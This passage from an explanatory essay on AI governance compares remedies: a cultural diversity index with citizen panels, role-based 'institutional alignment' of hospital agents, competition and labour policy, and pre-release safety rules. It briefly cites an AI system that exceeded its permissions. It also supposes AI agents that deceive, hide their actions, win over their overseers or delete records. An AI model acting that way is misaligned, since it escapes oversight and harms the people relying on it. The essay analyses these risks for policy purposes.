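- R measures how much people interact with one another compared with AI.
- D measures how diverse AI output is compared with human culture.
- The four weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1 and reflect a community's priorities.

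Citizens chosen by lot would help set these priorities, and their decisions would bind regulators. Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities would have guaranteed seats, because rules based only on the values of dominant groups could themselves push other cultures aside. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, so the citizens could decide before the technology had changed their preferences.

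If any of the four measures fell by more than a set number of points within a year, regulators would have to investigate. This trigger is poorly suited to a gradual danger, because if the limit were five points, a measure could fall by four points a year, from 90 to 50 in a decade, without prompting an investigation. Sahoo also includes warning levels that would make the citizens reconsider their decisions, so catching a slow decline would depend heavily on where those levels were set. The index mostly measures who made or chose something rather than its quality, so human propaganda could raise the score and a good AI tutor could lower it.

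### Which remedy fits which danger?

Aligning individual models is the most direct remedy when a system exceeds its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. It does little to prevent gradual disempowerment or to stop a campaign from using an obedient model to flood voters with misleading claims.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect the next leap in intelligence to be social. They favour "institutional alignment", which would control AI agents through roles and checks like those in human organisations. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) propose a design along these lines in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*. In a hospital, for example, separate agents might act as a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate. Each role would specify the agent's duties, the evidence it may use, its authority and when it must involve a person.

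Suppose the administrator agent recommends sending a patient home, and the advocate objects that nobody there can look after her. The agents would exchange claims and evidence in a fixed format, and if they couldn't agree, a doctor would decide. The system would record the exchange, so an auditor could examine both the decision and how the system reached it.

Ratto and colleagues have not yet tested the design. Its main weakness is that all three agents might run on the same model and share its mistakes, as the debating copies in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments often did. Human institutions get some of their independence from employing different people with their own reputations to protect. Using different models would help, although different models also make similar errors. Checks inside a company's system also don't restrain the company, which chooses the agents' roles.

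Competition and labour policy deal with that outside power. Competition law could stop one or two companies from deciding what everyone's AI will argue for. But Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for much of the pressure to replace people, so more AI companies might speed up gradual disempowerment. Labour policy could limit this by giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI. State payments to replace lost wages would protect workers' living standards, but would depend on a government that no longer needed their work.

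Gopnik's comparison with print suggests regulating AI as societies have regulated other cultural technologies. Print came to have copyright, libel law, and editors who answer for what they publish. Similar rules could help with misinformation and with payment for the people whose writing trained the models. They are less suitable for AI agents, because a lawsuit would come only after an agent had, for example, deleted a hospital's records. Safety rules that apply before use, such as those for medicines, would be a better model for agents.

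People who disagree about what AI is can still support many of the same measures:

| Measure | Reason if AI may become a powerful agent | Reason if AI is a cultural technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests before release | To find deception and overreach | To avoid relying on a company's claims about its own product |
| Strict limits on what agents can reach | To contain a system that pursues the wrong goal | To stop companies from putting other people at risk |
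| Reliable records of what agents do | To catch a system that hides its actions | To establish which person or company is responsible |
| Limits on mass persuasion by AI | To stop a system from winning over its overseers | To stop its owners and customers from buying influence |

Measures that people agree on may still be ineffective. Sahoo would require AI companions and tutors to disclose that they are AI, and many critics of chatbots would agree. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of political messages might work better, since these limits removed the AI's lead in persuasiveness in their experiment. But the limits would also remove useful information along with false claims.

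The camps disagree more about measures whose value depends on much more capable agents arriving, such as research into controlling systems cleverer than people. Both could support slowing down development, since a critic who expects no superintelligence might still want to give courts, schools and unions time to adapt. They would then disagree about when to speed up again. Those who expect superintelligence would wait for evidence that developers could control their models, while the critics would wait for rules that made developers answerable to everyone else.
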